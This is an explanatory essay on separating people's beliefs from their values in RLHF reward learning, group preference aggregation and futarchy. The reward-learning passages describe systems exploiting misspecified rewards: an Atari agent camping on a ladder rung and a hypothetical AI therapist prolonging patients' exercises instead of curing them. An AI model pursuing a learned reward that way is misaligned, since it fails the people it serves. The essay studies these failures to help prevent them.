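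*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing people's beliefs changes their preferences. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that drove well, and another watched one that drifted across lanes and crashed. Both groups then compared pairs of clips in which a car drove the same route legally, once quickly and once more cautiously. The group that had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than the other group did, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only the answers they gave with the highest confidence. The crash video may also have changed people's values by making them care more about crashes. But the written comments suggest that beliefs changed too, since people who had seen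 the crashes described the car as less safe.

A fast route along a cliff can be good or terrible, depending on whether the car ever slips. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend showing raters how the system currently behaves, so that they judge clips with accurate beliefs about it. This corrects people's beliefs instead of separating them from their values, and it works only for beliefs the developer can correct. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines the related approach of getting people to judge clips the way the formula already assumes.

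*SP3O* (2026) changes the formula instead. Its score is close to the bootstrapped return, but the added term is the future reward expected if the system carries on behaving as it does in the clip. Estimating this is easier for people than working out the best possible behaviour. However, the model allows only limited error in their estimates, whereas the Alignment Theorem allows V to be badly wrong.

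### When the value function becomes the reward

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy matters only if the usual formula does real harm. Rewarding a system for reaching states that people think are promising may do little harm, since it could simply encourage the system to do a task the way a person would. It can even help. Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback sometimes trained a system better than the task's true reward did, and suggested that people's answers may give more guidance partway through a task.

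Marklund and colleagues, who supplied the example of Alice and her vegetables, show that the harm can be as bad as possible. They say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value function V* if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β that is above 0 and no more than 1. The numbers c and k only change the unit and the zero of the scale. β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the learned reward is nine parts true reward and one part value function. V* assumes correct beliefs and the best possible behaviour. Because the task never ends, V* adds up how far future rewards rise above or fall below their long-run average.

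The example is a world with three states. In the common state, the system receives a reward of 0. It can stay there or try to reach the instrumental goal, but each attempt has only a small chance, ε, of succeeding. At the instrumental goal, it receives a reward of −1 per step, and it can stay for any number of steps or move straight to the terminal goal, where the reward is M. After one step at the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

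Let M be 20 and ε be 1 in 100. The intended policy, or rule for choosing actions, is always to move on. One full round then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 a step. A system that never leaves the common state does better, because it earns 0.

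Now suppose that the learned reward has a degree of conflation of 0.1:

| State | True reward | V*, counted from the common state | Learned reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The instrumental goal has a high V* because it is one step away from a reward of 20. Adding one-tenth of V* raises the goal's reward from −1 to 0.96. Under the learned reward, the intended policy earns about 0.21 a step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.96. A system that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 a step.

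In this world, any degree of conflation above about 6 per cent has the same result. The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it falls as the terminal goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach. If M were 2,000 and ε were 1 in 10,000, the intended policy would still earn about 0.20 a step, but conflation of 0.06 per cent would be enough to mislead the system. Theorem 1 states that for any degree of conflation, however slight, the system earns −1 a step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The required M and ε depend on the degree, and in any one world of this kind, a slight enough conflation does no harm.

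Theorem 2 shows how the usual procedure can produce complete conflation. Suppose people score clips by the bootstrapped return, but the system assumes they use the partial return. Suppose also that each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The reward in that state is the same for both clips, so a person's choice depends only on the difference in V* between the states where the clips end. The system's formula contains only rewards, so the system treats this difference as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state world with ε at 1 in 100, such a system ends up earning −1 a step for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value function.

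These people had no false beliefs, since V* is the correct value function, but the system still fails. It assigns reward to the instrumental goal because of a true belief about how to reach the terminal goal. False beliefs make the problem worse. Marklund and colleagues prove in the extended version of their paper that the usual procedure recovers whatever value function people have in mind, even if it is incorrect.

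Mistaking the cumulative advantage for the reward is less dangerous when beliefs are correct. In the three-state world, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −1.19, because it carries a penalty of 1 and brings the system no closer to the terminal goal. A system that used advantages as rewards would therefore move on. Marklund and Van Roy prove that correct advantages rank policies in the same order as the true rewards. But errors in learning the advantages can still do damage. Marklund and colleagues report that systems trained on approximate advantages did poorly in the experiments in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

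### Where the error is severe

According to Marklund and colleagues, the three-state world is so sensitive because a state with a high reward is hard to revisit, while a state with a high V* but a below-average reward is easy to revisit. A system can then collect the learned reward for nearly succeeding far more often than the reward for success. In the 5 × 5 grid, by contrast, the robot can stay at the goal forever. If it mistook a correct value function for the reward, it would still go to the top right corner, because no other square has a higher V.

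An AI therapist might work in an environment with both features. Patients with obsessive compulsive disorder often practise holding back from a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. Marklund and colleagues imagine a system that learns from comparisons of therapy transcripts to reward these short exercises. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the reward, so the system earns the most by repeating one-minute exercises indefinitely. The developer would probably notice and correct this fault, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

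*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes systems trained on nine video games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. One system climbed to the top rung and stayed there, while its learned reward remained high. In Private Eye, a system moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him.

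These cases resemble the three-state world, but they are weak evidence that people's expectations caused the failure. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, presents the ladder as a result of human choices, but in most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments a program labelled the clips according to the game's real score, so the labels contained no expectations about what would happen next. The human contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. The failures persisted only when the researchers froze the reward function and stopped collecting feedback. If a developer keeps asking for comparisons, people can mark down a system that is stuck on a ladder.

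The theorems on severe misalignment cover only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also accept that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. They show that a small amount of conflation can be disastrous, but they don't show how often this happens.

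### Errors that come from the data

A learned reward function can also go wrong when the comparisons don't reflect anyone's beliefs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained simulated robots on comparisons generated from the true reward. In nearly all the clips for a task that involved feeding a patient, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction correlated with success. The learned reward kept increasing as the spoon moved that way, and the robot moved it towards the back of the patient's head. The robot succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for one trained on the true reward. On an itch-scratching task, the success rates were 1 and 97 per cent. Yet the learned rewards predicted the preferred clip in more than 90 per cent of new pairs like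 those in training.

The mistaken causal belief in these experiments arose in the learned reward function, not in a person. More varied clips, including some in which the spoon goes past the mouth, can correct it. More data wouldn't fix the kind of conflation in Theorem 2, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data and a system that predicts people's choices perfectly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects people's reasons along with their choices, to keep learned rewards from relying on accidental patterns like the one in the clips. Reasons might help with conflation too, since a person who says "it's closer to the treasure" has named a means.

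*RENEW* (2026) goes further and asks people about cause and effect directly. The method starts with a system that plans using a learned model of the world, which may contain errors such as a robot passing through a wall. Asked which clip is better, a person might choose the one with the impossible shortcut because it reaches the goal sooner. *RENEW* instead asks which clip is more physically plausible, and uses the answers to correct that model rather than the reward function. This suits facts that anyone can judge by eye, such as whether walls are solid. People have no such intuition about how demotion affects a forum, so developers may do better to show them the consequences before asking for a rating, which a later section covers.

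Even an objective free of causal beliefs can be dangerous if it gets people's values slightly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system maximising such an objective will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

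## Combining the beliefs and values of several people

After asking users for their beliefs and values separately, a platform still needs one objective for all of them. The simplest method is to average the probabilities, average the utilities, and choose the action with the highest resulting expected utility. Ana, Ben and Cara give civility under demotion an average probability of 0.7 and subtract an average of 20 points for lost reach. Demotion then scores 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50, the same as leaving the posts alone. If the trial shows that the true probability is 0.8, the score rises to 60.

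This assumes that a point means the same to all three users. Since the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, the developer has to choose a common unit, for example by making everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1. The averages can also favour an action that everyone opposes, which is a harder problem.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with a duel. Two men have agreed to fight, and either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, losing (which is fatal) at −5, and calling the duel off at 0. If each man thinks he will win with probability 0.9, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer to fight.

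Their beliefs can't both be right, because the two chances of winning add up to 1.8. Suppose instead that they agreed on a probability p that the first man wins:

first man's expectation = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5

second man's expectation = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 5 = 1 − 6p

These add up to −4 whatever p is, so at least one of the men would do better to back out. The first should fight only if p is above 5/6, and the second only if it is below 1/6.

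Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the principle has no force when people agree on an option for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. In his main example, a poor country could have a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour at no cost. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their country's old way of life. The others value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else.

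The same problem can arise on the forum. Dan is the user who enjoys hostility and thinks demotion makes people angrier. He and Ana give each option the same score, so both vote for demotion. But Ana should want demotion only if it raises the chance of civility above 0.6, and Dan only if it lowers the chance below 0.4. Averaging their beliefs gives a 0.5 chance of civility after demotion, and averaging their values makes civility and hostility worth 50 each. Demotion then scores 40, after subtracting 10 points for lost reach, and leaving the posts alone scores 50. Using the averages would therefore mean leaving the posts alone, even though both users voted for demotion.

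*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) turns this into a test, in which a unanimous preference counts only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. The duel and the agreement between Ana and Dan both fail. Trade between people with different tastes passes, because tastes can't be wrong, whereas at least one of two incompatible beliefs must be wrong.

Mongin also considers some agreements spurious when people share the same factual beliefs. In his example, everyone knows the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't. The narrower test seems more useful for an AI objective, because it picks out the agreements that evidence could break up. The bridge's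 supporters in this example have no factual mistake to correct, and ordinary compromises often look much like their agreement.

### Which condition gives way

Choosing different averages would not remove the conflict. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider any procedure that meets these conditions:

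- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values.
- If all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an action when everyone prefers another.

They prove that such a procedure must always take its beliefs from one member, a dictator, and ignore everyone else's.

Even making one man a dictator over beliefs isn't enough for the group to endorse the duel. If the group adopts the first man's belief, the duel's expected value is 0.4 for him and 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4 for his opponent. The group will endorse the duel only if it also gives the first man's values more than eleven times the weight of the second's.

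A developer could avoid the impossibility by letting the group's beliefs depend on its values, but then the platform's forecast of what demotion does would change with how much people mind losing reach. Dropping the expected utility formula may not avoid it. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that, under stated conditions, the impossibility also holds for a much wider class of preferences.

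According to Mongin, most writers give up the requirement to respect every unanimous preference, usually arguing that a group's choices should be as consistent as a rational person's. Mongin thinks this needs its own defence, and offers a more direct argument. An observer who ranks two options needs a reason, and under the Pareto principle that reason can come only from the people concerned. If they agree for conflicting reasons, the observer has no basis for ranking the options. The observer doesn't have to oppose what everyone wants, and the argument leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

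Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the principle to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one, and its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

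Surprisingly, a condition that applies only when people agree on probabilities also determines how to pool beliefs that conflict. The proof starts with an event that everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between a bet that pays a prize if the event happens and one that pays the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof shows that only a weighted sum can respect all agreements of this kind, provided that people can divide events as finely as they like.

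The theorem therefore supports averaging beliefs and values separately, although ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. It doesn't determine the weights, which can be different for beliefs and values. A platform could weight everyone's values equally but give more weight to the forecasts of people who have been right before. A later section covers a public agency that weights rival models by how well they predict. Separate averaging also gives a sensible result for the duel. With equal weights, the group gives each man an even chance of winning, so each man's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, and the group has no reason to endorse the fight.

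### When averaging beliefs loses information

Averaging can still give badly wrong results when people have seen different evidence. Mongin's example is an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without telling each other what they drew. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball will say 0.1, since the other person must also have drawn white for the number to be even. Someone who drew a black ball will say 0.9.

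If both people say 0.1, every weighted average of their answers is 0.1. But the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. The two people would reach the same conclusion if they heard each other's answers. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this objection to the restricted principle, which can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know. It adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the principle would already know enough to pool their information.

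In the forum example, Ana and Ben should therefore discuss the evidence behind their estimates of 0.8 and 0.5 before anyone averages them. Ana may have seen demotion work on a forum much like this one, while Ben may have seen it fail somewhere quite different. Drawing a causal map together, which a later section covers, is one way to bring out such evidence.

Collecting ranges of probabilities, as Manski suggests, doesn't remove spurious agreement either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example of two politicians who accept the same set of probabilities and still agree on a policy for conflicting reasons. A developer who checked only that people's ranges matched would not notice that their reasons conflict.

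### Respecting the choice all the same

Many people hold that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people they bind, which is a serious argument for doing what everyone has chosen, whatever their reasons. On this view, a platform whose users all vote for demotion has a mandate, and should not discount their votes because it dislikes their forecasts. Mongin treats this democratic principle as separate from the Pareto principle, because a vote is a decision and not just a report of what someone prefers. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democracy, but not a reason to doubt democracy itself.

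Another argument is that hardly any agreement would hold after close inspection, because a developer who traces the consequences far enough will find conflicting beliefs behind almost any shared value. Some economists respect unanimity about final outcomes but not about uncertain ones. Mongin reports the objection that no outcome is really final, and finds it powerful. The effects of civil discussion, for example, are uncertain because they depend on what people go on to do with it, and two users who both value it at 100 may expect quite different effects.

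The developer would also gain a good deal of power by choosing the weights, the common scale and the list of outcomes, since a different choice can reverse the result. Using such numbers to overrule a unanimous vote is much harder to justify than using them to settle a split one.

These arguments are strongest when the people who choose also bear the consequences and know that others disagree with them. The two duellists probably meet both conditions, and Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that the men's agreement doesn't give society a reason to favour the duel, not that it shouldn't take place. Ana and Dan differ because neither knows what the other expects, and the people whose posts lose reach may have had no vote. The platform could show each of them the other's forecast and ask again. If they both still wanted demotion, overruling them would be harder to defend.

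### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Averaging gives a careless guess as much weight as a careful forecast unless someone sets the weights. A betting market could set them instead. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces this idea to his 1999 article. He calls it futarchy when a government or other organisation uses it to make decisions. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) quotes his slogan, "vote on values but bet on beliefs."

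On the forum, users would first vote on a measure of success, such as the percentage of discussions free of abuse three months later. Traders would then buy and sell two contracts. The first pays out according to that percentage if the platform demotes angry posts, and traders get their money back if it doesn't. The second pays out according to the same percentage if the platform doesn't demote angry posts, and traders get their money back if it does. If the first contract trades at 80 and the second at 50, the platform demotes the posts. Ben can bet against demotion if he is confident, but he will lose money if he is wrong.

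People's values affect the outcome only through the measure. Cara's concern about lost reach has no effect unless voters include it in the measure, which may be a poor proxy for what people care about.

Conditional prices also may not show what an action causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares them to medical statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin has little effect. Similarly, traders might think the platform will demote posts only when its moderators expect a fight. The price of civility given demotion would then be low, even if demotion helped.

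Always choosing the option with the higher price doesn't solve this. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If someone finds out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and B's buyers will get their money back. If B always lands heads, they will win.

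Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market on Manifold, a forecasting site, and announced that the truth about coin B would come out 24 hours before trading closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed B up to 90 per cent. The article still treats the set-up as an edge case that careful design can avoid.

Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased, and explains that the bias comes from information that arrives after traders set the prices but before the decision. He would let insiders trade, and would announce the timing of each decision just before making it. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the market can include waiting as an option. Making some decisions at random also works, because a coin toss gives no information about the forum. Dynomight agrees that the bias can be fixed but argues that every fix has a drawback,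 and offers a proof that changing the payouts alone can't remove it. With random decisions, the platform must sometimes take the option that traders expect to be worse. A platform willing to do that could also learn directly from the randomised results, so the market would mainly help it decide sooner.

Incentives are also a problem. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes earlier work showing that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by bringing about a worse decision. It also cites later work on when the decision-maker needs to randomise.

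### Trials of futarchy

Optimism, a blockchain network, tried futarchy from March to June 2025 alongside its usual grants council. The market and the council each chose five projects from the same 22. The goal was to increase users' deposits in the projects on a group of related networks over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

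The market and the council chose two of the same projects. Deposits at the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than at the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cut-off. The market also picked the worst performer of all the chosen projects. Its forecasts implied growth of about $239 million across its five picks, about $200 million more than actually occurred. A critic replied that the council was a poor comparison because it had worked from little more than a list of names.

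Optimism's follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tested whether grants caused growth by comparing projects just above and just below the market's cut-off. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts adjusted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the result fits the way Optimism worded the question. Forecasters had to estimate how much each project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. They could therefore do well by picking projects that were already growing, whether or not the money helped.

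The choice of measure also drew criticism. One commenter in the discussion of Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* said that most of the change in deposits came from movements in cryptocurrency prices, and that the measure ignored inefficient use of grants, for which the council had marked some projects down. This is partly a dispute about what Optimism should value, which no forecast could have settled.

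Other trials have been smaller or harder to interpret:

- The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, used real money. Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets launch for Unichain lending protocols* set out a first round in July 2025 to award $100,000 to one of four lending services. The Uniswap Foundation (2025) later reported a grant to one of them, Morpho, and about $70,000 in forecasters' trading.
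- Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes a market on how one man would rate films if he watched them. He gave four of the five films between 23 and 37, and one 76. The company partly blames selection for the gap between prices and ratings, because he is more likely to watch films he expects to enjoy. The film he had picked himself came closest to the market's estimate.
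- Manifold's traders used conditional markets to play rock-paper-scissors against one user, and won 4–3. Choosing at random would have won about half the time.
- *Futarchy in decentralized science* found that past decisions by a research-funding group all matched what futarchy would have recommended. But no market took place, and the researchers supplied the expected outcomes themselves, already knowing how the votes had gone.

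MetaDAO uses futarchy to make decisions with real money. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen teams have put proposals through it. MetaDAO measures success by the price of a project's own token, so the values that count are largely those of the token's holders.

None of these trials compared a market with averaging people's stated probabilities, so they give a developer little reason to prefer one to the other. Optimism's market ranked projects about as well as a council did, but it predicted amounts poorly. A platform needs those amounts to weigh a gain in civility against a loss of reach.

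### What pooled labels teach a system

In RLHF, developers usually fit one reward function to the answers of many raters, as if all the answers came from one slightly erratic person. With σ at 10, Ana votes for demotion 88 per cent of the time, and Ben and Cara each do so 27 per cent of the time. If their votes are pooled in equal numbers, 47 per cent favour demotion. The formula turns this into a gap of about −1, so the system learns that demotion is very slightly bad. It treats the factual dispute between Ana and Ben, and the conflict of values between Ana and Cara, as random errors.

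Pooling Ana's and Dan's votes gives a worse result. Each votes for demotion 88 per cent of the time, so the system learns a gap of +20 in favour of it. Averaging their beliefs and values separately gives a gap of −10, against demotion. A developer who judged label quality by how often raters agree would not notice the problem.

The size of this error depends on how beliefs and values go together. For each rater, the benefit of demotion is the change it makes to the chance of civility, multiplied by how much more the rater values civility than hostility. Across many raters:

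average of (change × value) = average change × average value + covariance

The covariance measures how far people's beliefs and values rise and fall together. Ana, Ben and Cara all value civility 100 points above hostility, so the covariance is zero, and averaging their final scores gives the same 50 as averaging their beliefs and values separately, then multiplying the averages. Ana expects a change of +0.3 and values civility at +100, while Dan's figures are −0.3 and −100. Each person's final score is 30, although their average expected change and average value are both zero. The apparent benefit comes entirely from the covariance, and hiring more raters like these two would only increase the system's confidence in it.

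The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose two raters prefer an answer that urges someone to confront a friend. One expects the confrontation to save the friendship and wants that, while the other expects it to end the friendship and thinks that would be for the best. They give the same label, and the system learns to recommend confrontation. To catch such cases, a developer could ask a sample of raters what they expect each answer to lead to and how good that would be, then check whether any single forecast, if they all accepted it, would lead all of them to prefer the answer they chose. No such forecast exists for Ana and Dan, so any trial that settled what demotion does would turn at least one of them against demotion.

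## Experiments on judging stand-in measures instead of real goals

Ana, Ben and Cara always combine their beliefs and values correctly. Cara, for example, weighs a gain of 30 points from civility against a loss of 40 from reduced reach. Few real people do this arithmetic when they vote or rate an answer. If they get it wrong in their heads, their verdicts will misrepresent them, even when their beliefs are true and their values are clear.

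People find it hardest to weigh attributes when one is a proxy, such as emission levels used as a measure of illness. In 1976 Keeney and Raiffa argued that weighing a proxy requires inferences that may be too complex for people to make consistently. Fischer and colleagues tested this claim in an experiment on pollution control.

### Weighing emissions instead of illness

Each participant made two sets of assessments. One set concerned outcomes described by the cost of pollution control and the amount of illness due to pollution. The other described outcomes by cost and emission levels. Expected utility theory links the two:

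U(emission level) = sum over amounts of illness of P(illness | emission level) × U(illness)

By this formula, an emission level is exactly as bad as the illness a person should expect from it. Each participant's answers about illness set the standard for their own answers about emissions, so nobody has to decide how bad illness really is.

Nearly all the participants gave emissions too much weight by this standard. The bias was large and led to a substantial loss of expected utility in a simulated policy decision. A policy based on what participants said about emissions would have served them worse than one based on what they said about illness.

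An invented example shows how the error can arise. Suppose illness could range from 0 to 1,000 cases a year and the cost of control from $0 to $40 million. A resident would pay $100,000 to prevent one case, so preventing all 1,000 is worth $100 million to them, or 2.5 times the full range of cost. With high emissions, there is an 80 per cent chance of 200 cases and a 20 per cent chance of 700, an average of 300. With low emissions, there is an 80 per cent chance of 100 cases and a 20 per cent chance of 200, an average of 120. Cutting emissions from high to low prevents 180 cases on average, so the resident should pay up to $18 million for it.

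Fischer and colleagues considered three shortcuts that people might use instead, which they called best guess, worst case and relative importance. As the names suggest, someone can consider only the likeliest amount of illness, or only the worst. Someone who relies on relative importance starts from a general attitude, such as "health matters more than money", and doesn't work out how much cost they would accept for a particular cut in emissions. The resident might then give emissions the same weight they would give illness:

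| How the resident judges the cut | What they compare | What the cut seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 300 cases with 120 | $18 million |
| Best guess | 200 cases with 100 | $10 million |
| Worst case | 700 cases with 200 | $50 million |
| Relative importance | Health with money, at 2.5 to 1 | $100 million |

The results strongly favoured relative importance, a shortcut that would also explain why the bias ran in one direction. Illness has other causes, and even high emissions don't always lead to much of it, so cutting emissions from the highest level to the lowest reduces the expected number of cases by less than the full range of illness. People who give emissions the same weight as illness will therefore usually overstate what a cut in emissions achieves.

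People might also dislike emissions for reasons unrelated to illness, such as haze or damage to forests. The extra weight would then reflect a real value that the illness description left out, and comparing the two sets of answers would wrongly count it as a mistake. Anyone who repeats the exercise should ask people what else they associate with the proxy.

The same error could occur on the forum. If the platform asked Cara to weigh angry posts against lost reach, she might treat angry posts as incivility itself and give their removal far more than the 30 points her own beliefs justify. If she overstated the value of removal by just over a third, she would vote for demotion.

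### Stable answers can still be wrong

Laskey and Fischer (1987), in *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, found that people's values about pollution are clear enough to measure. They asked people about air pollution policies described by their cost to consumers and by the illness and deaths that would result. The answers were quite reliable and changed little over two weeks. They fitted a simple model, which added up a score for each of the three consequences, to the answers from one session, and it predicted the answers from the other session very accurately.

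This stability makes it reasonable to ask people about outcomes such as illness, but it doesn't show that their answers are correct. The resident who always gives health 2.5 times the weight of money will overvalue the cut in emissions by the same amount today and in two weeks. A developer who checks raters by showing them the same pair of answers twice would find this resident perfectly reliable.

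### Predicting the goals first

If people misjudge proxies, a developer could ask them for their predictions and their values, and let a computer do the sum. Butler, Dyer and Jia (2006), in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, examined a method of this kind by simulation. Their decision maker begins with a fixed list of attributes, as a shopper does when a website lists the specifications of laptops. Under the direct method, the shopper gives each specification a weight. Under the two-step method, the shopper first identifies some objectives, such as working quickly and travelling light, and predicts how the specifications affect each one. The shopper then gives weights to the objectives only, and a formula works out the rest:

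implied weight of an attribute = sum over objectives of (effect of the attribute on the objective × weight of the objective)

In the simulation, the two-step method produced preferences with less error than direct weighting did, unless there were only a few attributes and objectives.

This seems odd at first, because the two-step method needs many more judgements, and each can be wrong. With three attributes and two objectives, it needs six predictions and two weights, while the direct method needs three weights. With ten attributes and four objectives, it needs 44 judgements, while the direct method needs ten.

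A simplified calculation, separate from the simulation, suggests why the larger problem can still come out better. Suppose every judgement is typically off by 20 per cent, and the errors are independent. A prediction multiplied by a weight is then off by about 28 per cent, since √(0.2² + 0.2²) is about 0.28. With a single objective, this product is the whole implied weight, so the direct method is more accurate. With two equally important objectives, the implied weight is the sum of two products whose errors partly cancel, so the error falls to 28/√2, or 20 per cent, the same as for the direct method. With four objectives, it falls to 14 per cent. The advantage would be greater if people weigh attributes less accurately as the list grows.

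The forum dispute involves only one action and two things people care about, so asking for beliefs and values separately would probably do little to reduce random error. The benefit would have to come from avoiding shortcuts such as relative importance, or from finding mistaken beliefs.

Errors cancel out only when they go in different directions. If Ben is convinced that demotion achieves nothing, his implied gain from it will be zero however carefully he states his values, and asking him again won't help. A moderator who had noticed that demotion tends to turn out well might give a better answer without any theory of why it does. The two-step method can therefore do worse than a direct judgement when the predictive model is poor, although it keeps the faulty prediction separate from the values, so someone can replace it.

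Simulation results also depend on the errors that researchers build into the simulated person. To learn how real people err, researchers have to ask them.

### When splitting a judgement makes it worse

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that errors in the same direction compound when people multiply their estimates. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, the product is 44 per cent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Suppose Cara overstates both the gain from demotion and the worth of civility by a fifth. Her benefit from demotion becomes 0.36 × 120 = 43.2 points instead of 30. This exceeds the 40 points she subtracts for lost reach, so she would wrongly appear to favour demotion. If she overstated one and understated the other by a fifth, the benefit would be 28.8, close to the correct 30. Errors in the same direction are a real danger here because a person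 who badly wants civility may also be too hopeful about what will bring it.

MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people to estimate facts they were unlikely to know. One group estimated each quantity directly, while another estimated parts of it, which the researchers then combined. Between 30 and 65 people answered each version of a question. An error ratio of 2 means that an answer was either twice or half the true figure:

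| Quantity | Typical error ratio, direct | Typical error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the United States per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Bank failures in the United States in 1993 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants to the United States per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |

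The experiment covered ten quantities. Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of the six that were in the millions or billions, and worsened them for three of the four that were below 5,000. Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants only gave people more chances to be wrong, because they were just as unsure about each part as about the total. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a question only when people are very uncertain about the total, and preferably when they know more about the parts.

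Causal beliefs usually take the form of probabilities, which can't exceed 1. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes a way to split these estimates into parts too. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Sometimes they gave a probability directly, and sometimes they gave probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers then combined. The combined probabilities were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The method seemed to work by reducing random errors and making the probabilities less extreme.

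Cara could estimate the effect of demotion in this way by considering whether the users it affects will resent it:

P(civility) = P(resentment) × P(civility | resentment) + P(no resentment) × P(civility | no resentment)

If she puts the chance of resentment at 0.4, and the chance of civility at 0.5 with resentment and 0.8 without, the overall chance of civility is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. If each of her three estimates is typically off by 0.1, independently of the others, the result is typically off by about 0.08, slightly better than a direct estimate that is also off by 0.1. But if she is too optimistic by 0.1 in all three, the result is too high by 0.13. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derive a general expression for how the random error in such estimates depends on the characteristics of the component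 judgements.

### Splitting judgements of value

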